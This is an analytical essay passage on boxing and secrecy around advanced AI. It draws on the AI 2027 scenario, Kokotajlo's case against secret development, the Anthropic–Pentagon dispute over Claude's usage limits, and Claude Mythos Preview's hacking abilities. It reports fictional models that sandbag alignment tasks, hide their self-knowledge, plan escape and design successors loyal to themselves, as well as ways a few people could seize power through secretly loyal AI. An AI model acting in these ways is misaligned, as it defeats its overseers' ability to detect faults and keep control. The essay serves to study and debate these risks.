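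| A mathematical proof that the engineers' own circuit always multiplies correctly | Moderate: it rules out a costly class of errors | A proof checker can verify every step | Low, if nobody has to read the proof; it may still miss faults outside the theorem |
| A machine design: a complete new chip | High: it could speed up all later training | Simulations and prototypes, which cover only the cases engineers think to test | High: a hidden fault would be in every computer that uses the chip |

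The most useful output is also the most dangerous, a trade-off Brown described. The shortest output isn't necessarily the easiest to check, since a proof millions of lines long may be easier to verify than the word "no". The harm from a short answer depends on what people do with it. If the company asks its AI whether the next model is safe to use, no program can check the one-word answer, and a false "yes" could do more damage than a bad chip.

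A company could ask for the chip and a proof that it meets a written specification. This would get more of the benefit while keeping some of the protection, but the proof would cover only what the engineers had written down. If they required the chip to multiply correctly but forgot to prohibit it from leaking data, a chip that multiplied correctly and leaked data would pass.

Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for most of what a company wants from a self-improving AI, such as better training methods, useful products and good advice. If the company accepted only outputs that a program could check, it would have a specialist in mathematics and parts of engineering instead of the general researcher it had hoped for.

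### Developers connected their systems anyway

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard the whole idea as out of date. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that sceptics used to assure them nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. Developers have since connected their models to the internet, let them run code, and given them access to people's email and calendars, because more capable products earn more money. Yudkowsky and Soares cite 2024 research that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models.

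They also argue that a box would fail if anyone used one. They imagine an AI that may talk only to a woman named Alice, whose job is to get miraculous new technology from it. To build anything beyond human invention, Alice has to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, which makes her the AI's arms and legs even if it never manipulates her. Feynman's visitors would have carried answers out because they wanted them, while Alice does so because it is her job. A company that shows an AI's outputs only to its engineers puts all of them in Alice's position.

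Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people lose the safety of the box as soon as they let the AI affect the world enough to be useful. The Riemann proof suggests that this is too strong, because people got something valuable that no one at Anthropic fully understood and could confirm it without following any instructions from the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is much more convincing for new technology, which people have to build and run to benefit from.

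Developers chose to connect their models to the internet, but that doesn't prove they had no alternative. A company could connect its models for ordinary work and require checkable answers for a few decisions, such as changes to the systems that monitor its AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a company that held its AI back further would lose to a more reckless one, much as Yudkowsky argued in 1998. A rule for all developers would remove that disadvantage within the countries that enforced it, but the governments that would have to make the rule may want the unrestricted system for themselves.

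## AI 2027 and the case against developing AI in secret

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) describes month by month how a company might keep its best models from everyone except one government. The scenario is fiction based partly on forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

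### OpenBrain and its 250 insiders

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In January 2027 it is training Agent-2, a model that triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to focus on using Agent-2 for its own research.

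In AI 2027, about 250 people officially know what Agent-2 can do, and several Chinese spies also know. Of the 200 who work for OpenBrain, 140 try to make the models more capable and 10 work on alignment. The 50 outside the company are officials from the White House, the defence and energy departments, and two agencies that deal with AI safety and cybersecurity.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefs the government because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the project, and might find out anyway. Officials are most interested in Agent-2's value for cyberwarfare. They discuss nationalising the company, decide against it, and add security requirements to its defence contract. The requirements come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. The White House then places military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. Later, when everyone on the project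 needs a security clearance, the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk to outsiders.

OpenBrain had promised to share models with the British safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment. The promise therefore doesn't cover a model that stays in-house, and Britain isn't told about it.

By September, 300,000 copies of a later model, Agent-4, do a year's worth of algorithmic research every week. An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to it improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests it was deliberately doing them badly. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

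The public first learns about Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide what to do, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. Cabinet members and military leaders come to depend on the successor's advice, and in 2030 AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They discover that Agent-4 has been hiding what it learned about its own workings, and the company shuts it down. Humans stay in control, but that control rests with a committee of 10 to 20 people.

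Agent-4 doesn't escape from its data centre in either ending. AI 2027 argues that an AI in its position would have more to lose from being caught than it could gain outside. Agent-4 only has to do its assigned job of building the next model, and OpenBrain's engineers have no reason to stop it. Limiting its outputs to those engineers therefore doesn't protect against the main danger in the story, and it excludes the researchers who eventually find the problem. Publicity alone isn't enough either, because the leak happens in both endings, which differ in how two committee members vote.

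### Forecast and story

Kokotajlo and colleagues based the events up to the end of 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI's own contribution to AI research makes prediction much harder. Their median guess was that AIs would go, over the course of 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. They thought this could plausibly take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. From October 2027 onwards, they were guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

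They also chose many details, such as the size of the circle of insiders and the committee's votes, to make the story complete. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, explains that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth working out even if it is unlikely. If a story needs ten developments, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a chance of about 11%.

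The discovery of Agent-4's sabotage is one of the less certain developments. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would catch such a model, in which case there would be no memo to leak and no vote. The slowdown ending is meant to show how people might most plausibly keep control from the same starting point, and AI 2027 warns that it isn't a recommendation.

They have since revised their dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The group judged its early-2026 chapter on the automation of coding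 very accurate and its mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI companies into one national project. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security OpenBrain has when China steals from it, though they thought the protection of model weights in particular might be better.

Readers who doubt the dates in AI 2027 can still take the secrecy it describes seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI already have stronger models than the ones they sell, and a company could act as OpenBrain does with little more than such a model and a reason to keep it secret.

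### Too few people to notice a fault

Kokotajlo made the argument directly in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He estimated that leading companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expected the delay to grow because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

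During those months, only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo wrote that they would have to decide, for example, whether the AI should obey the government or the company if the two disagree, and whether the company should retrain a model so that people can follow its reasoning, if this would take months and make the model less capable.

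Kokotajlo thought such a group would probably end up with a misaligned AI that it believed to be aligned. People can see and fix some faults in a system's behavior, but other faults lead the system to prevent people from noticing them. Once a system is more capable than its overseers, one such fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He compared this with rocketry, where SpaceX's new rockets still blow up even though the company can simulate launches using well-understood physics. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will learn.

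The case against secrecy is moral as well as technical. People outside the project would bear the risk without knowing about it, and if the AI turned out to be aligned, the insiders would have unprecedented power over them. Kokotajlo feared that even well-meaning leaders might keep that power, for instance because they expected to go on trial for reckless decisions they had made.

He proposed that companies publish what their internal models can do, along with a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Companies would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers test every model in internal use, under heavy monitoring, and let employees criticise the safety case in public. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems.

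More researchers can help for the same reason that more readers were dangerous in the sealed laboratory. If each researcher independently has a 0.5% chance of finding a hidden fault, 10 researchers will probably miss it, but 1,000 have a 99.3% chance of finding it. Letting thousands of people talk to a persuasive AI gives it more people to win over, but outside researchers who can't release the model or approve its work would be much less useful to it than OpenBrain's engineers. A harder problem is that the researchers may all use the same methods, and if no known test can reveal the fault, even 10,000 of them will miss it.

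There is some practical evidence that small groups miss things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, recently assessed the risk that leading companies could lose control of their models. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), the person who ran the assessment says METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss them. When the team could finally consult more people, they raised many considerations it had missed. In a separate exercise, one METR employee tested a company's systems for three weeks but couldn't tell his manager how it was going. This is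 one evaluator's account, and METR would benefit from more access, but it describes the problem Kokotajlo predicted.

### The Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo cited the American atomic bomb programme as a precedent. He wrote that its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He added that some of its physicists worried the first test might ignite the atmosphere, did calculations, and decided among themselves that the test was safe.

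The history mostly supports Kokotajlo. The War Department hid the Manhattan Project's cost in other parts of its budget, and nearly all members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In 1944, officials told a few congressional leaders, who then helped get the money approved without telling their colleagues. This strengthens the comparison, because Kokotajlo expects a president who learns the secret to help protect it too. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb.

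But the Manhattan Project's secrecy did work against Germany, the rival the project was meant to beat. German physicists interned in England were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. Secrecy can fail against one rival and still work against others, so the chance that China might learn an AI company's secrets doesn't show that secrecy is useless.

The physicists who worried that the atmosphere would burn could also use known physics to calculate whether it would. Kokotajlo expects that people arguing about an AI's motives will have to rely more on speculation and less on calculation. A small group is more likely to get such a question wrong, because its members have to use their judgement and most of them want to continue.

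### How a small group could seize power

An AI that obeys its owners perfectly would remove the danger of misalignment but would also make the owners much more powerful. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix to *AI 2027* how a few people might use such an AI to take over a country. They refer readers to a longer report on AI-enabled coups by the research organisation Forethought.

A military coup today requires the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human army, whoever commands the AIs no longer needs the soldiers. A leader could also seize power more quietly, by replacing subordinates with loyal AIs and using political advice that opponents can't get. Elections might continue while the AIs manipulate public opinion well enough to decide the results.

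The AIs could become loyal to one person without anyone else noticing. If a company trains its models to follow the chief executive's orders, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. AI 2027 says this probably wouldn't be illegal. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until the models were running government offices and weapons.

This argument depends on the group having sole use of the best AI, or at least a long lead. If several companies have similar models, the others can use theirs to detect and resist the plot. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government removes that protection. To stay ahead of China, it effectively shuts down the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

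Bringing in officials could make a seizure of power harder. In the slowdown ending, all members of the committee must approve changes to the AI's goals, and each can read the records of how the others use it. The members support different candidates in the 2028 election, so they give both parties the same help. The same team later wrote in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) that the government's involvement in this ending left the chief executive as only one of several people in charge. They still considered it undesirable for one committee to hold so much power.

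Officials could also make it easier. Kokotajlo pointed out that a company's leaders would want the president on their side even if they were plotting against everyone else. If they kept him in the dark and an employee came forward, he might shut the project down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and had to be kept from China, he would treat the employee as a traitor. A reader replying to Kokotajlo's essay argued that telling the president just gives him the power, and called the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* "incredibly fantastical".

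The effect depends on whether each new person can command the AI or only block others from misusing it. Suppose the chief executive and the president each have a 10% chance of being willing to seize power, independently of each other. If only the chief executive can command the AI, the risk is 10%. If either can command it alone, the risk rises to 19%. If the AI acts only when both agree, the risk falls to 1%.

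A veto gives much less protection if the two can make a deal, or if one can dismiss the other. If a president fills all the government's seats with his own appointees, the committee gains only one independent person. Unlike a chief executive, he also already commands an army and a police force. Officials reduce the risk most if they come from Congress, the courts or the opposition, and if they can inspect how others use the AI but can't use it privately themselves. OpenBrain's first 50 officials all come from the executive branch, and many of them want to use the AI.

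### The case for keeping the research secret

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, made a strong case against openness in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), shortly after OpenAI announced that it would share its work freely so that no single company could control AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good and build up a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes what he learns, Dr. Amoral or anyone else willing to skip the testing can download it and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

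Alexander acknowledged that secrecy might let a company take over the world. He would have preferred constitutional government, but he thought human extinction would be far worse than rule by Google's founder. If AI could improve very quickly and was hard to control, he thought it made sense to accept a greater risk of tyranny to reduce the risk of extinction.

Kokotajlo used to hold a similar view. He changed his mind because he came to think rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcements would hardly speed them up. He also stopped hoping that good people would use such power well if they got it first. Alexander's ranking of the dangers could still be right even if Kokotajlo is right on both points. But the ranking supports secrecy only if secrecy makes extinction less likely, and Kokotajlo argues that a small, hurried group is more likely to miss a fault that causes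 extinction.

The AI Futures Project has gone further in favour of openness. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), part of a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, recommends publishing nearly all AI research while guarding the model weights. Companies would have less reason to race for a new method if competitors could copy it at once. Alexander supports the wider proposal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the two governments would first locate an estimated 98.5% of AI chips and move them to data centres that both could audit, so Dr. Amoral could read the research but would have trouble getting the computing power to use it.

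A reader responding to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) argued that this protection might fail. If researchers keep publishing, one of them may discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controlling large data centres will no longer help. The reader wanted governments to treat advanced AI research like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they know. American and Chinese researchers would work in each other's laboratories so that neither country feared being left behind. The rules would also slow the whole field, which the reader considered their main benefit. Google published the research behind today's language models, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

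One of the plan's defenders replied that such rules would damage public debate about whether AI systems were safe. Another asked what would happen when both governments had an efficient method and could run it in secret. The reader admitted that extinction would still be very likely then, and hoped only that the delay would give people time to find a solution.

Perhaps the best reason for secrecy is that publishing a method is irreversible, while a company that keeps one secret can still publish it later. Readers of *AI 2040* made this argument too, and one added that a newly published technique could make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, much more dangerous.

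Secrets also leak. The transparency plan gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders under different rules. If companies published nearly everything except the weights and some data, about 67% would get out. If researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, about 47% would still get out, mostly in researchers' memories. If they had to live on the site and stop communicating with anyone outside, the figure would fall to 14%. A company that lets only its engineers see an AI's work, and lets them go home at night, may lose about half of its ideas to outsiders while keeping the public from checking any of them.

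### Publishing the risks without the methods

Alexander argued against giving away working designs. Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do and whether they were safe, but he also wanted to keep the weights from terrorists. A company can decide separately whether to disclose that information and whether to release its designs or weights.

| What the company shares | How it helps outsiders judge the risk | What a rival or criminal gains |
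|---|---|---|
| Test scores for its internal models | They learn how far these are ahead of public models | Evidence that a capability is possible, but no method |
| Its safety case and evidence of misalignment | They can look for mistakes in the reasoning | Some knowledge of how the company monitors the model |
| Supervised access for researchers | They can run their own tests | A chance to misuse the model or copy its answers |
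| Training methods and code | They can look for hidden loyalties and risky techniques | Much of what it needs to build a similar model, if it has the chips |
| Model weights | They can run almost any experiment | The model itself, without the company's safeguards |

Publishing test scores and safety cases would let many more people judge the warnings, and would give rivals fairly little help. Kokotajlo argued that Chinese intelligence would probably know most of this already, and that arguments about safety don't help anyone build a faster model. Supervised access would do more to uncover faults the company had missed, but would need careful control over who took part. Alexander's objection applies mainly to training methods and weights, which a company has good reason to keep secret unless there is an agreement to control the chips.

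The line between what a company can safely publish and what it should withhold isn't always clear. In *AI 2027*, an evaluator finds that a version of Agent-3 can help amateurs design a biological weapon. The company could publish that finding and leave out the instructions. But when Agent-4 learns how its own mind works, it uses the knowledge to build a much more capable successor. The same discovery would help people check an AI's motives, so a company couldn't publish it for safety without also helping others build stronger systems. Official inspectors could examine such results without publishing them, though this would bring back some of the problems of limiting knowledge to a small group.

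A government may object to publishing even the test scores. If its officials want a model for cyberwarfare, they won't want an adversary to know how well it can break into computers, and they may classify evidence of its dangers along with evidence of its usefulness. A company that intends to publish what it learns about the risks should therefore commit to doing so before it signs a defence contract, because afterwards it may need the government's permission.

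## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

Anthropic signed a defence contract in July 2025, and within months it was arguing with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. The dispute went to court, so much of it is on the public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account and sets out the facts neither side disputed.

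American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the military's uses of Claude.

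The department knew about the two prohibitions and didn't treat them as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month review, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

Only the contract enforced the prohibitions, so Anthropic had to rely on the department's promise to follow them. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

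### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too. OpenAI and xAI accepted it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

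From December to early March, Amodei exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Lin described their emails as respectful, but two incidents made the department suspicious. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael thought the company was claiming the right to approve military operations.

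An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a defence software vendor. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court media reports identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The department's records don't show what worried the executive. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

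At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

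Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the department's latest draft included legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

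### Who decides what the military may do

The government's case starts with accountability. Voters elect the president, and Congress writes the laws that limit the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander whose plan depends on Claude also has to know that it will work. If Anthropic withholds two uses today, it could withhold a third next year. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system on which missions depend.

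The Pentagon also thought the prohibitions were unnecessary. According to DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's terms would mainly give a private company a say in what counts as surveillance or autonomy.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was practical. Amodei told Michael that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and said he based this on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. Refusing a use for that reason doesn't set military policy, just as a manufacturer doesn't set air force policy by refusing to certify an engine above a certain altitude.

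Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, officials might lawfully obtain a person's purchases, travel and public posts from separate sources. No agency has enough staff to combine such records for millions of people, but an AI could do it. A contract that permits every lawful use would permit this wherever the law hasn't yet prohibited it, and the government's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful.

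Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer answers much of the government's case, because a department that can't accept a seller's terms can buy from someone else, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. But the military couldn't switch immediately, and contractors had built Claude into their own products. The government's argument is more persuasive for a system the military already depends on than for one it is thinking of buying.

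Parnell's assurance supports Anthropic's position more than the Pentagon's. If the military didn't want either use, it would have lost little by agreeing to the prohibitions. Anthropic would have lost more by dropping them, because a later secretary might not share Parnell's view.

### What the government could compel

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defence. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts didn't have to decide how far the act reached.

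If the contract was the only obstacle, an order to supply Claude on the department's terms might have been enough, because the department already had the model. But if Claude itself refused a task, Anthropic would have had to train a different model, and it is much less clear that a law about filling orders lets the government demand a product the company doesn't make.

A supply chain risk designation instead excludes a supplier. Hegseth issued two, under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

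| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product in a way that disrupts or otherwise affects its function |
| What the designation does | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Removes Claude from the department's systems and stops contractors from using it in work for the department |
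| Latest ruling | Unlawful: Lin, August 2026 | Lawful: D.C. Circuit, by 2–1, September 2026 |

Under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures would not be enough. He must also explain to Congress which of those measures he considered. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

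Hegseth announced his decision before any of this had happened. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment himself. It was dated the next business day. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and the following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

Even a proper designation under section 3252 wouldn't have allowed everything Hegseth announced. The law doesn't let him exclude a company from other agencies, or tell contractors to stop dealing with it in work unrelated to national security systems. The government later conceded that he had no statutory basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

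### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and hadn't given the company a chance to respond first.

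Michael's assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this, and the government stopped relying on that claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the department tests each new model before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings people can't fully inspect.

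The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the second case, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It said it wouldn't lightly interfere with how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas didn't doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the company manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse tasks, and that the law depends on what the company does, not why. If Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, he thought the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

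There is some evidence for that worry, but it is limited. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The military's tests should catch most such refusals, though only in situations the testers think to try. Any AI model might fail unexpectedly, but Anthropic was also telling the department that it wanted to rule out certain uses.

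Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Her objection matters beyond this dispute because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the law could cover a model that refuses to help design a biological weapon. The secretary would still have to find a risk to national security, but he would have wide discretion over which safety measures were acceptable.

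The two courts can disagree about the designations without contradicting each other, since one law mentions an adversary and the other doesn't. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas pointed out that the department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, according to the extract from his opinion in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin pointed out that the restrictions were about two years old and that officials first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute.

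The timing fits both explanations, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the government. The scale of the response fits Lin's explanation better. A government that only wanted dependable military software had no reason to make its housing finance agency give up Claude, or to forbid defence contractors from using it for civilian customers. But Katsas was judging only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a contract dispute can explain more easily.

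Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, said the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

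### Claude and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The six-month phase-out allowed the military to keep using Claude. The court rulings establish that the military had Claude and was allowed to use it, but the accounts of how Claude was used in the war come from the press.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir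 says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision about a strike, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the one at Minab. His not knowing is consistent with the evidence in Lin's court that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. Anthropic therefore can't establish whether Claude contributed to the deaths unless the department or Palantir discloses the records.

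Anthropic's two prohibitions wouldn't have prevented this use. If an officer approves each target, the weapon isn't fully autonomous, however much the officer relies on the software. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Still, the faster people have to decide, the more likely they are to approve a machine's advice without checking it, as Sotala and Yampolskiy feared.

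### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told Lin that the government's measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, and it was never tested because Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. In that month, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's lawyers pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring.

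The remaining penalty is smaller. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

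Anthropic's terms lasted for about two years because the department was willing to accept them. When that changed, Anthropic could refuse the department's new terms but couldn't stop the military from getting AI from OpenAI and xAI, which had agreed to them. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because most of its business was elsewhere. A supplier that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

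## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted model whose users multiplied

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding ways to break into software. By then a court had suspended Trump's order against using Anthropic's technology. Within two weeks of the announcement, one agency was using Mythos Preview and others were negotiating for it.

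### What the model could do

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's developers don't know about. Every major operating system and web browser had some, and the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model found a way to combine several flaws to take complete control of a machine. Developers had repaired the flaws in all three examples before Anthropic described them.

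Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason. A rival that built a model better at general programming could therefore get the same skills without aiming for them, so Anthropic couldn't expect to remain the only company with them for long.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

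Mythos Preview also helped with Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a survey in which technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It concluded that the model didn't cross its threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

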